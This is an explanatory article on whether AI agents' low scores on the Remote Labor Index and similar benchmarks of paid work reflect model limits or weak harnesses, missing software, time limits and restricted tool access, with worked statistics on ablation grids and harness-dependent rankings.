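# Model limits, harnesses and tool access in AI agents' failures on paid work

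## What has to work for an AI agent to finish a paid project?

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task over many steps, such as editing a video or building a website, with little or no human help. Since 2025, researchers have tested agents on the kinds of projects that clients pay freelancers to do. Agents still fail most of them, and researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the models lack the skill. The other is that the test setup limited the agents through missing software, short time limits, poorly built programs around the model, or restrictions on what they could access.

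This disagreement centres on the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a test made up of 240 real freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, run it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best agent at launch completed 2.5% of the projects at least as well as the professional had. According to *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), the top score has since risen to 41.3%, achieved by Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026.

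### Model, harness and setup

The model is the trained network. It reads text and images and produces the next action or answer. It cannot open a file or start a program without a harness, the ordinary software around it. The harness gives the model the instructions and files, carries out its requests to run a command or open a program ("tool calls"), returns the results, handles errors and determines when the work stops. Many researchers call the harness a "scaffold". An agent is a model and a harness working together on a task.

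Tool access means the software, files, websites, accounts and hardware that the agent is able and allowed to use. The test environment, or sandbox, is the isolated computer the agent works on, including the programs the testers installed, their network rules and their time limit. The budget is the money, time and computing power the testers let the agent use. "Setup" means everything except the model.

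Agents also differ in how they operate a computer. A command-line agent types commands and writes code. A computer-use agent reads screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. Some harnesses let a model do both.

### From five pictures to five animations

In one of RLI's public examples, a client with a new earbud design wanted five short MP4 animations for marketing and 3D models of the earbuds and their case. The clips had to show the silicone tips, the stem (which swaps out to replace the battery), the charging case, and the left and right marks. The client supplied five pictures: three views of the earbuds, one of the battery mechanism, and one of the case. According to Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), the professional reported 60 hours of work, making this one of the longest of the ten public projects. OpenAI's GPT-5 also attempted it, and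 Mazeika and colleagues include the result among their examples of failure.

The harness must first give the model the brief and all five pictures. If it passes on only the file names, or shrinks the pictures until the left and right marks blur, it spoils the job before the model has produced anything. If the pictures arrive intact, the model then has to work out a three-dimensional shape from a few flat views.

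Next the agent needs a 3D program such as Blender, which is free and which a command-line agent can control with Python scripts. The test environment must already include Blender, or its network rules must let the agent download it. Without it, the agent may draw spheres and cylinders with a plotting library or ask a video generator for a clip of some earbuds. A generated clip leaves the client without a 3D model, and five separately generated clips would probably show five slightly different products. A weak AI model might take the same shortcuts even with Blender installed, so nobody could tell from the finished video whether the cause was the AI model or the missing program.

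If Blender is available, the model writes a script that shapes the bud, stem and case as separate parts, because the stem comes off in one of the clips. Long scripts seldom run the first time. The harness should return the full error message so that the model can correct the script, but a poor one cuts the message short or stops after a few failures. Getting the curve of the silicone tip right depends on the model's ability.

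The agent should then render a still image and check whether the stem is slightly detached from the bud. That requires a harness that can send images back to the model and a model that can detect the gap. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents that could not verify their own work and fix mistakes, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking means looking at the result and trying it out. Either weak vision in the model or a harness that never returned the image would produce this pattern.

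The time limit matters most when the agent renders the clips. Suppose each of the five clips lasts ten seconds at 24 frames a second, for a total of 1,200 frames. Rendering alone would take ten hours on a machine that takes 30 seconds per frame, or 40 minutes with a graphics processor that takes two. In a one-hour session, the default in RLI's first computer-use tests, no model could finish at that quality on the slower machine. A resourceful model might still simplify the scene or lower the resolution and deliver something a client would accept, so the outcome depends slightly on the model even under a hard time limit.

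The remaining steps are dull, and agents often fail at them. The agent has to export everything in formats that open, save it in the right folder, and stop. By this point the job may have produced more text than the model can read at once, in which case the harness has to condense or drop the older parts. If the line about left and right marks is lost, the finished work will probably lack those marks. Stopping at the right moment depends on both the model, which declares the work finished, and the harness, which either accepts that or requires another check.

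### How the Remote Labor Index works

Scale AI chose freelance projects because they are self-contained and come with a clear brief and a price, which makes it easier to see what agents can do on their own. The team collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, discarded the unsuitable ones and added a few dozen from elsewhere. The final 240 fall into 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including video and animation, computer-aided design, architecture, audio production and data analysis. Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the deliverable that a professional produced. The team keeps 230 of the projects private so developers cannot train models on them.

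The professionals reported a mean working time of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5. The mean price was $632.60 and the median $200. A few very large jobs, of up to 450 hours and $22,500, raise the means, so the medians better describe a typical project.

However, the hours a project takes a person are a poor guide to whether an agent will fail at it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 2026 results in which success rates did not fall as human working time rose. Models took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. The 60 hours of human work on the earbuds project therefore measure how much the agent would save the client, but are little help in predicting whether it would succeed.

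Three human judges independently compare the agent's deliverable with the professional's, and the majority decides. Each judge reads the brief, opens both sets of files in a web viewer and decides whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The judge then rates it as worse than the professional's, as good, or better. The automation rate, RLI's headline figure, is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is rated as good or better. An agent that delivers four excellent earbud clips but leaves out the fifth will most likely get a zero for the project, the same as an agent that delivers an empty folder. The team also asks judges which of two agents came closer and uses their answers to compute an Elo rating, like those used in chess, which reflects partial progress.

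To make the verdicts fair, Mazeika and colleagues told judges to forgive an agent any minor flaw that the professional's version also had. They rechecked every pass by hand, and when they re-judged a random sample of 50 comparisons, they found no good work that a judge had wrongly failed. They also report that judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence about close calls because nearly everything failed. Two judges who each passed 3% of deliverables at random would agree about 94% of the time. The team expected agreement to fall as the agents' work improved.

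RLI leaves out a good deal of remote work. It excludes projects that require talking to the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. It also excludes work that judges could not inspect in the web viewer, including desktop applications and much of the programming behind websites. The organisers dropped most writing categories too, because models could already do many of those jobs and they would have learned little from including them.

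These choices affect the dispute about why agents fail. An agent on RLI cannot fail by mishandling a client or a colleague, and the organisers checked that each brief contains everything the job requires. But the agent gets no help. A freelancer unsure how the battery stem detaches could message the client, or show a draft and revise it, whereas the standard instructions forbade agents to ask questions. Brand and Burnham point out that the viewer rule also tilts RLI towards multimedia, which needs specialised programs and a lot of computing power. A poor setup therefore probably hurts an agent's results more on RLI than it would in a test of report writing.

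### Two readings of a low score

One reason to blame the models is that agents failed at almost everything even after Mazeika and colleagues had tuned the instructions and supplied image, speech and video generators. They concluded that the systems of 2025 were far from able to handle remote work on their own, and they linked many failures to gaps in the models' skills. Agents did succeed at a few things, such as logos, sound effects, short reports and interactive charts, but these were mostly jobs where the hard part was text or a single image. An agent that gives up because it lacks software can also be said to lack skill, since a competent freelancer would find a free substitute and learn it. Better conditions didn't help much at first, either. Brand and Burnham report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached only about 4% after the organisers had added software and extended the time limit.

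The case against the setup starts from what the professional had: 60 hours, a familiar workstation, the programs of the trade, and the ability to watch each clip before sending it. Nobody would measure a 3D artist's ability by an hour's work on a borrowed computer with no modelling program. On this view the early scores suffered from under-elicitation, which means that the testers measured less than the models could do because the setup was poor. Brand and Burnham thought this likely for the first round of tests, and Mazeika and colleagues themselves expected better results from harnesses built more closely around particular models. The short list of successes fits this reading as well. Agents made acceptable logos and advertisements when they had an image generator to make them with. (They had a video generator too, and mostly failed at video, though a tool that makes short clips is a poor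 substitute for an animation program.)

The automation rate cannot settle the matter, because it belongs to a model and a setup jointly. The public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists each agent's best result whichever harness produced it, and the entry "Codex GPT 5.5" puts the name of a harness and the name of a model on one line. Some simple arithmetic makes the difficulty plain. Suppose an agent finishes a project only when the model has the skill and the setup supplies the means, and suppose the two are independent. Then

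share of projects finished = share the model has the skill for × share the setup is adequate for.

A score of 2.5% could come from a model with the skill for 2.5% of the projects in a perfect setup, a model with the skill for all of them in a setup adequate for 2.5%, or a model with the skill for a quarter of them in a setup adequate for a tenth. In real projects, skill and setup are not independent, since a skilled model can work around some missing tools, but the score alone would still not be enough to determine either.

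The judges' comments describe faults in the deliverables but give limited evidence of what caused them. Mazeika and colleagues found that 45.6% of deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupt or unusable files, with some deliverables in several groups. In one example, a video ran for eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes. The model may have stopped early, the video generator may have offered only short clips, or the session may have run out.

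Calling a failure a model limit means claiming that it persists under every reasonable setup tried, so that only a different model would remove it. A single score can't show this, because it comes from a single setup. Two scores can't show it either if both the model and the setup changed between them, as they did while RLI's top score rose from 2.5% to 41.3%. Suppose an animation project requires both a model that can shape an earbud and access to Blender. If testers switch to a better model and install Blender at the same time, and the animations then come out well, both changes were necessary and the improvement can't be credited to either one alone.

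## What software, time and access did agents have in the first tests?

The first RLI scores, published in October 2025, came from six agents that Mazeika and colleagues tested in three kinds of setup. Two agents were finished products with their own harnesses. The other four were models that the team ran in a command-line harness or on a Linux desktop, each with its own tools and instructions.

### Three setups and seven scores

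The finished products were Manus, from a Chinese company of the same name, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. The team gave them the project files, a short prompt and a list of file types that the judges' web viewer could open, and otherwise relied on what their makers had built in.

xAI's Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ran in OpenHands, an open-source harness for command-line agents. The team added three AI models as media generators: gpt-image-1 for making and editing images, tts-1 for speech, and a preview version of Google's Veo 3 for video. In the prompt, the team told agents to "absolutely use these tools" wherever a project called for their capabilities. Agents also had to install any software the generators depended on, so they could add at least some programs themselves.

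Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as a computer-use agent on a remote machine running Ubuntu Linux. A harness built by Scale AI also let it edit files and run typed commands. Mazeika and colleagues list no media generators among its tools. A session lasted one hour by default, the only time limit they report for any setup. They ran GPT-5 in both this harness and OpenHands, and used its OpenHands score in the main results because it was better.

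Every agent had instructions to deliver only what the brief described and to ask no questions, but the prompts otherwise differed. The desktop prompt named functions to call if the agent couldn't find the input folder or lacked permission to save a file, which suggests that earlier runs had hit such problems. Only Sonnet 4.5 had an instruction to take screenshots of its output and check their quality. It also had a harness that could manage more than a million tokens of working history (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). GPT-5 had neither on the same desktop. Most agents had no instruction to check their output, which may be one reason agents delivered work they had plainly never looked at.

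The average deliverable cost $2.34 in model fees and no run reached $30, whereas freelancers had earned a median of $200 per project. Mazeika and colleagues don't report how many desktop sessions reached the one-hour limit, so the low spending could mean that agents declared the work finished too early or that some ran out of time.

The table gives the scores, with the number of projects worked out from each percentage.

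| Agent | Setup | Automation rate | Projects passed, of 240 | Elo (professionals = 1,000) | Value of projects passed, of $143,991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | Finished product | 2.5% | 6 | 509 | $1,720 |
| Grok 4 | OpenHands | 2.1% | 5 | 468 | $858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ubuntu desktop | 2.1% | 5 | 441 | $1,280 |
| GPT-5 | OpenHands | 1.7% | 4 | 436 | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | Finished product | 1.3% | 3 | 454 | $520 |
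| GPT-5 | Ubuntu desktop | 0.8% | 2 | 431 | $858 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenHands | 0.8% | 2 | 411 | $210 |

Manus finished first by one project, and only four projects separated the top agent from the bottom one, so luck on a couple of projects could have changed the ranking. The Elo ratings, which also reflect partial progress, place ChatGPT agent third instead of fifth, but still put every agent far below the professionals.

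The table can't be used to rank the setups either, because every model except GPT-5 appears in only one of them. The team generated most of Manus's deliverables in June 2025, before GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 were released, so most of its work came from older models. Manus still beat both newer models, which a better harness could explain.

 This is weak evidence, since the lead over Sonnet 4.5 is one project and ChatGPT agent, also a finished product, passed only three.

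### Two conclusions from the same result

Scale AI said in its announcement that the best agent's 97.5% failure rate showed AI was not yet capable of complex professional work on its own. It described agents as good at creating things from a simple prompt but bad at complex editing or following a precise brief with many steps. Bing Liu, its director of research, said in Tech Brew's *AI agents still majorly struggle with real-world work* that most frontier models still struggled with complex tool interactions, ambiguous briefs and long tasks.

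Each of the three difficulties Liu identifies also depends on the setup. How well an agent uses tools depends partly on which tools it has. An ambiguous brief is harder for an agent that isn't allowed to ask questions, and a one-hour session limit affects long tasks most.

Mazeika and colleagues were more cautious in an appendix than the announcement was, writing that models could not yet take full advantage of computer-use environments. They also expected harnesses built around particular models to produce better scores. If they were right, the harnesses caused some of the 97.5% failure rate. Scale AI's conclusion holds for the 2025 agents as tested, but the same models might have completed some of those projects in a different setup.

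### Epoch AI's critique

In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Brand and Burnham judged that none of RLI's harnesses suited the files its projects require, such as engineering drawings, layered Photoshop images and 3D models.

Their first objection concerns software. Adobe Photoshop and Autodesk Fusion 360 don't run on Linux, so an agent on the Ubuntu desktop had to use free programs that Brand and Burnham consider less capable, such as GIMP for images and FreeCAD for engineering design. The test environments also came with little relevant software installed. An agent could try to install more, but on the desktop the download time counted toward the one-hour limit.

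The missing programs probably mattered more for some projects than for others. One of RLI's public examples asks for bathroom designs and furniture layouts for an apartment. The client accepts the 3D scene as a Blender file, so a free program is enough for that part. But the client also wants the floor plans as DWG files, the format of Autodesk's drafting software, which would have been harder for an agent on Linux to produce.

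Brand and Burnham's second objection is that the OpenHands prompt pushed agents towards the supplied generators. If an agent used Veo to make a video, the video had Veo's flaws, such as garbled lettering. A client who ordered an explainer video with bold on-screen text would have rejected it, and RLI would have counted the failure against Grok 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Veo had generated the lettering.

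They also objected to the time limit, which they describe as one hour for the models in general. Mazeika and colleagues report that limit only for the desktop. This matters because four of the six agents in the main results never used the desktop, and a fifth, GPT-5, did better without it.

Brand and Burnham ran no experiment of their own. The RLI paper describes the operating system, the generators and the hour, and from these details they infer that the setup "likely" lowered the scores. Opus 4.5 later scored 4% in an improved setup, but the model was also new, so that score can't show whether the setup made a difference. Apart from the setup, Brand and Burnham found the low scores unsurprising because the projects are long and models across the field were weaker with images, sound and video than with text.

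### Four kinds of fault

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the judges' comments from roughly 400 evaluations into four groups: corrupt files, incomplete work, poor quality and inconsistencies between files, the last of which affected 14.8% of deliverables. The judges saw the finished files but not the steps that produced them. The desktop harness recorded every action, but the four groups are based only on the judges' comments.

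A missing program can easily cause corrupt or unusable files. An agent that has no software for a format may write the file with a script and then be unable to open and check it. A session that ends during an export can leave half a file, and the permission errors mentioned in the desktop prompt could leave an empty folder. Mistakes by the model could have the same results. It could leave the folder empty by saving its work in the wrong place, or produce a broken file by giving a text document the extension of a drawing.

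The time limit is the obvious explanation for incomplete work, at least on the desktop. The apartment project requires three bathroom designs with at least three rendered views each, six furniture layouts and a set of technical plans, and an hour is not long to make them on a machine without a 3D program. But a model that loses track of a long list would also leave items out, however much time it had. Missing software could also lead to incomplete work if the agent delivered the parts it could make and skipped the rest.

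Some of the poor-quality work, the largest group of failures, seems to stem from the agents' tools and instructions, though most people would blame the model. Judges complained of robotic voice-overs, and the voice in an OpenHands run came from the speech generator that the team had supplied. The judges' training materials warned them about images made of pixels where the brief required vector graphics, which stay sharp at any size. An agent that follows a firm instruction to use an image generator will make that mistake. However, a more skilled model would have noticed the requirement and written the vector file as code, which requires no special program.

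An experiment on a different test shows that instructions alone can affect quality. For OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models on office work in *GDPval*. They gave GPT-5 a new prompt that told it, among other things, to turn its documents into images and check the layout before submitting. The agent then inspected its work this way in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and experts' preference for GPT-5's work rose by five percentage points. The model could already look at its slides under the old prompt, so that prompt accounts for some of the bad ones. But most files still had serious errors even though the agent almost always checked its work, which suggests that GPT-5 often couldn't see what was wrong or couldn't fix it.

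In one RLI failure, a house's appearance changed from one 3D view to the next. The agent likely generated each view separately, as happened with the earbud clips. A short session gives agents more reason to take this shortcut, even when a 3D program is installed.

The failure of a ring design project described by Scale AI seems to have more to do with the model. The client supplied a picture of a ring and asked for a different cut of diamond. The agent ignored the picture and delivered two newly generated rings that didn't match each other. If this agent ran in OpenHands, it had a tool that could edit the client's image but didn't use it for that purpose. But Scale AI doesn't name the agent, and no such tool was listed for the desktop.

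The size of each group helps in deciding what to repair first, but the groups can't be divided up between models and setups.

### How two other tests equipped their agents

Brand and Burnham compared RLI with two tests of office work. One is GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, mostly with research and writing tasks. The other is APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Vidgen, Fennelly and colleagues built it at Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, and describe it in *APEX-Agents* (2026). Agents scored much higher on both than on RLI, but the work, the grading and the setups all differed.

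| | RLI | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 | 1,320 (220 public) | 480 |
| Average time for a professional | 28.9 hours | 7 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Software | Finished products, OpenHands or Ubuntu desktop | For OpenAI models, Python with more than 100 libraries | Nine office applications |
| Web access | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reported limit on a run | One hour (desktop only) | None | 250 steps |
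| Grading | Experts compare with a professional's work | Experts compare with a professional's work | An AI model checks a list of criteria |
| Best score at launch | 2.5% | 47.6% | 24.0% |

GDPval came closest to giving agents everything they needed. Patwardhan and colleagues let OpenAI's models search the web and run code, and they installed LibreOffice, a free office suite, and libraries for audio, video and computer-aided design. They also left out tasks that require proprietary software. Missing software can therefore explain much less of a failure on GDPval than on RLI, where the agents had less software and the projects required more.

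Even so, the GDPval scores compare models together with the software used to run them. Patwardhan and colleagues ran Claude through Anthropic's own web interface to include its file-creation feature. Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with 47.6% of its deliverables rated as good as the professional's or better, and it did especially well on formatting and slide layout. A good file-creation feature would improve both, so some of Claude's advantage may come from the interface.

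APEX-Agents puts the agent in a simulated office with an average of 166 files, many of them irrelevant to the task. Vidgen and colleagues switched off web search so that others could reproduce the results, and included every file the tasks require. As on RLI, agents could not ask for help. The nine applications came with 63 tools, and two of the banking scenarios had another 187. Brand and Burnham report 79 tools.

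An agent on APEX-Agents started with almost none of these tools loaded. It had to look up the ones it needed and add them to a "toolbelt". This kept tool descriptions from filling the model's context window. Brand and Burnham suspected this setup held models back. Many of the tools are thin wrappers around well-known Python libraries, so a model that can already use the library has to work out the wrapper's commands. They thought a harness built around writing code, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, would do better.

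About a quarter of agents' calls to their ten most-used tools were to add tools to the toolbelt or inspect them, which lends some support to the complaint about managing tools. The usage figures don't show whether this overhead caused any agent to fail a task.

In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) later tested the suspicion about wrappers. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on all 480 tasks, using a newer version of the environment with only 20 office tools. On average, the share of grading criteria the models met was 6.2 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 8.7) with a command line and no office tools than with the office tools and no command line.

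This is good evidence that a command line helps, but it doesn't quite confirm what Brand and Burnham suspected. The original agents already had a tool for running code, and they used it more than any other. Their setup was closer to another condition that Mak and colleagues tested, in which models had both the command line and the office tools. Those models scored about the same as models with the command line alone, so removing the wrappers from the original setup might have changed little, unless choosing among 63 tools was much harder than choosing among 20.

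Other results from Vidgen and colleagues limit how many of the agents' failures the APEX-Agents setup can explain. The step limit hardly affected the leading models. Gemini 3 Flash, the top scorer, ran out of steps in 3.2% of its runs, so a higher limit could have raised its 24.0% score by at most about three points. The team also ran every agent eight times on each task. GPT-5.2 passed 23.0% of the tasks on an average attempt but 40.0% at least once in eight. The setup was the same each time, so the tasks it passed on only some attempts must have been possible with the tools and files provided, although a clumsy tool may have made success less likely.

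These scores are now well out of date. Mercor (2026) reported in September that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 passed 68.6% of the tasks in a revised version, APEX-Agents 1.1. Mercor had changed the task descriptions, tools, environments and grading, so the rise from 24.0% reflects both better models and a different test.

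## How can a model's limit be told apart from a weak setup?

Dividing a rise like the one on APEX-Agents between its causes takes an ablation, an experiment that changes one component and holds the rest fixed. Such an experiment estimates probabilities. An agent that attempts the same project twice may pass once and fail once, so each pairing of a model and a setup has some chance of success on each project:

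P(success | model, setup)

The vertical bar means "given". RLI's automation rate estimates the average of this chance over 240 projects, for one model in one setup. The dispute is about whether the model or the setup keeps that average low.

### What counts as a model limit

A project is beyond a model's limit if the chance of success stays low even with the best reasonable setup anyone has tried. "Low", "best" and "reasonable" each need a careful definition.

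Showing that an agent is unlikely to complete a project takes repeated attempts. After one failure, the upper limit on its chance of success, at 95% confidence, is still 95%. After ten failures in a row the limit is 26%, and after thirty it is about 10%. Thirty attempts at one animation project would also require thirty rounds of human judging, so a claim about a group of similar projects is much easier to support than a claim about one.

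The best setup may differ from project to project. One harness might suit animation and another audio, and a model that passes animation projects in the first and audio projects in the second has the ability to do both. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that harnesses differ in this way in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. They analysed about 30,000 agent runs on nine benchmarks and estimated an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more with the harness than with the model.

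If a project counts as passed when any setup passes it, though, each extra setup also gives the model another chance to pass by luck. GPT-5.2 gained 17 points on APEX-Agents from extra attempts alone, with no change to the setup. A fair comparison would be between one attempt in each of eight setups and eight attempts in a single setup.

"Reasonable" is meant to exclude setups that do the task for the model. Putting a finished 3D model of the earbuds in the input folder would raise the score without showing anything about the AI model's ability. A harness that includes a general guide to Blender seems fine, since a freelancer could read one too. A harness with a script for modelling earbuds is harder to classify, and people who disagree about such cases will disagree about where the model's limit lies.

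A model limit is always provisional under this definition, because another setup might still work. The case for a limit gets stronger when testers remove the specific obstacle critics point to and the model still fails.

### Why a success is more informative than a failure

One genuine success shows that a model has the ability in at least one setup, but a model that fails in one setup may still succeed in another.

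In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in four harnesses on ClawMark, a test of 100 workflows that extend over several days. The model averaged 12.0 points out of 100 in Codex CLI and 70.4 in OpenCode on the same tasks. Someone who saw only the Codex CLI score might have concluded that the model couldn't do the work.

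The model MiniMax M3 averaged 58.5 in Codex CLI, so the harness could support the work. The model that failed there could do the work too, and only the combination of the two failed. Another model's success in the same setup therefore shows that the setup doesn't make the task impossible, but it may still be a bad setup for the model that failed. Testing the setup with a person has the same limitation. If a 3D artist couldn't finish the earbud project in an hour on RLI's Linux desktop, that would be strong evidence against the setup, but even if the artist succeeded, the desktop might not suit GPT-5.

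Successes need checking too, because the harness may have produced them. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined a test in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable simulated service. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, but a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result, so the models had almost nothing left to decide. The scoring program also checked only the form of the submission, not whether the records were correct. When the researchers gave those decisions to the models and compared the submissions with the true records, eight models that had looked alike had scores ranging from 0.974 to 0 on a scale of 0 to 1.

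Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that a score supports a claim about a model only if the model itself makes the decisions the test is meant to measure. RLI mostly meets that condition, since no harness there can animate an earbud by itself. The media generators are an exception. If Grok 4 passed a logo project by calling gpt-image-1, most of the drawing ability came from gpt-image-1, while Grok 4 wrote the request and chose what to deliver.

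A single success is also weak evidence of reliability. A client who gets an acceptable animation on one attempt in eight, and can't tell in advance which one, still has to check all eight.

### A two-by-two example

When both the model and the setup have changed, testers can separate the effects by also running the old model in the new setup and the new model in the old setup. The scores in this table are invented.

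| | Old setup | New setup |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2% | 5% |
| New model | 6% | 16% |

The score rises by 14 points from the top left to the bottom right. The new setup alone adds 3 points and the new model alone adds 4. If the effects simply added up, making both changes would give a score of 9%. The other 7 points are the interaction, the gain that appears only when both changes are made.

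How much of the 14-point gain is credited to the setup depends on which change is counted first. If the setup changes first, it gets 3 points and the model gets 11. If the model changes first, it gets 4 points and the setup gets 10. Both splits use correct measurements, so a company that sells harnesses or models would presumably quote the one that favors its product.

The usual remedy is to average the two orders, which gives the setup (3 + 10) ÷ 2 = 6.5 points and the model (4 + 11) ÷ 2 = 7.5. This average, called the Shapley value, splits the interaction equally, with 3.5 points to each side. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) applies it to errors in loan-loss forecasts, also to get an answer that doesn't depend on the order.

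The equal split is a convention, and it can give a poor idea of what to do next. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) divides a search agent's work into four roles and measures all 16 combinations of trained and untrained roles. In one model, training the reasoning role alone added 0.1 points, yet that role's Shapley value was 10.3, nearly all of it from interactions. Someone who saw only the 10.3 might train just that role and gain almost nothing. The four scores in a two-by-two table are therefore more useful than the two averages computed from them.

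The size of the interaction also depends on whether effects are added or multiplied. In the invented table, the new setup alone multiplies the old model's score by 2.5, and the new model alone multiplies it by 3. If these effects multiply, the two changes together should give 2% × 2.5 × 3 = 15%, close to the table's 16%. So the 7-point interaction doesn't require any special fit between the new model and the new setup. We would expect roughly that much if success requires both skill and adequate means, and the two are independent.

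Even all four scores leave something out, namely which projects passed. Suppose the table describes 100 projects and neither change ever turns a pass into a failure. The 14 new passes could then break down in several ways, including these two:

| What it took to pass | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new setup would do | 3 | 0 |
| Only the new model would do | 4 | 1 |
| Either change was enough | 0 | 3 |
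| Both changes were necessary | 7 | 10 |

Both cases produce the same four scores, so only results for each project can tell them apart. In case A, the old setup was the only obstacle on three projects, while in case B it never was, because a better model would have got past it every time. The difference matters for forecasts, since in case B better models alone would eventually make three of the repairs to the setup unnecessary.

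Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, recommend the two-by-two grid as the smallest valid design, with the same tasks, computing environment, grading script and stopping rules in every cell. They tested three models in each of three harnesses on 100 programming tasks, with two attempts at each task. Each model came first in one of the harnesses, and changing the harness reversed the order of two models in six of nine comparisons.

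However, some of those swaps depend on tiny differences. In one harness, Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.4 by 59.0% to 58.5%, a difference of one solved attempt out of 200. Chance could easily produce a lead that small, so counting the swaps overstates the evidence for an interaction.

The time needed for judging is probably the main reason nobody runs large grids on paid projects. Mazeika and colleagues report that an RLI judge needed 11.4 minutes on average to decide whether a deliverable passed, and each deliverable has three judges. A two-by-two grid on all 240 projects would therefore take about 550 hours of judging. Testing two models with every combination of two harnesses, two sets of software, two time limits and two sets of instructions would mean 32 cells and nearly 4,400 hours. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five harness components, but on two sets of short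 questions that a program can grade. The full grid was worthwhile there because it showed that adding a planning component lowered accuracy on average on both sets.

### GPT-5 on a command line and on a desktop

The RLI paper compares two setups for the same model. GPT-5 passed 4 of the 240 projects (1.7%) as a command-line agent and 2 (0.8%) as a computer-use agent. Mazeika and colleagues cite this result as an example of models not yet making full use of a desktop.

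The 95% confidence intervals are 0.6% to 4.2% for the command line and 0.2% to 3.0% for the desktop, so they mostly overlap. Both use Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for rare events. The interval for the difference runs from 1.5 points in the desktop's favour to 3.4 points in the command line's favour.

GPT-5 attempted the same 240 projects in both setups, but these calculations treat the two scores as if they came from separate sets of projects. A paired test can take the shared projects into account. It ignores projects on which the two setups had the same outcome, since those can't favour either one, and checks whether the remaining projects split more unevenly than coin tosses would. This requires the result for each project, and the published totals don't show whether the two projects passed on the desktop were among the four passed on the command line.

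With numbers this small, though, there are only three possibilities:

| Passed in both setups | Command line only | Desktop only | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 63% |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 69% |

Even in the case that most favours the command line, two equally good setups would differ this much by chance half the time. To bring that probability below the usual 5% threshold, the command line would have had to pass at least six projects that the desktop failed, and fail none that the desktop passed.

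The Elo ratings also reflect partial progress, so they draw on many more projects. GPT-5's two ratings were only five points apart, which on RLI's scale means judges would prefer the command-line version about 51% of the time. The two setups therefore produced work of about the same quality.

A larger gap would have been hard to interpret too, because the setups also differed in their media generators, time limits and instructions. The desktop agent could type commands as well as click, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of typing versus clicking.

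GPT-5 passed at least four and at most six different projects across the two setups, so it failed at least 234 of the 240 in both. Choosing the better of these two setups for each project would have raised its score to 2.5% at most. Those 234 failures may reflect a model limit, but the evidence is weak because GPT-5 apparently had one attempt per setup and critics have plausible complaints about both setups.

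### Do different harnesses rank models in the same order?

A broader way to use crossed results is to ask whether the best model in one harness is also the best in another. Hardy and colleagues measure this with what they call inter-scaffold reliability ("scaffold" being their word for the harness). It compares the differences between models that two randomly chosen harnesses would share with the differences that would change from one harness to the other:

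inter-scaffold reliability = (M + T/n) ÷ (M + T/n + H + R/n)

- M is the variance in the models' overall ability.
- T is the variance that arises because different models are good at different tasks.
- H is the variance that arises because different models suit different harnesses.
- R is the leftover variance, including chance.
- n is the number of tasks.

The result lies between 0 and 1. At 1, the models rank the same in every harness, apart from ties. Near 0, a model's rank in one harness barely predicts its rank in another. With many tasks, the terms divided by n shrink and the formula approaches M ÷ (M + H).

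The values ranged from 0.151 to 0.852 across the nine benchmarks. The lowest was on Online-Mind2Web, where agents carry out errands on live websites. The variance that depends on the harness was more than five times the variance that two harnesses share. The highest was on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published research from its code and data. The harness-dependent variance on that benchmark was only about a sixth of the shared variance.

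A website task may depend more on how the harness presents the page and carries out clicks, whereas reproducing research mostly involves running code, which many harnesses handle in much the same way. If so, RLI's multimedia projects might fall nearer the low end, but that is a guess, and Hardy and colleagues did not analyse RLI. The first RLI results are not enough to calculate the figure, because only GPT-5 ran in two harnesses and a ranking needs at least two models in each.

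The estimates are rough. The 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web, which had results from two harnesses, and from 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard, which had results from three. A value can also be low because the models are close in ability, so even small harness effects change their order.

Hardy and colleagues also estimate how reliably each benchmark ranks models when results are averaged across harnesses. For Online-Mind2Web, the reliability is 0.148, and an infinite number of similar tasks would raise it only to 0.153. Rankings of complete agents, meaning a particular model in a particular harness, were much more reliable, at 0.935 or higher on every benchmark. A leaderboard can therefore be a sound guide to which agent to buy even when it doesn't reliably show which model is best.

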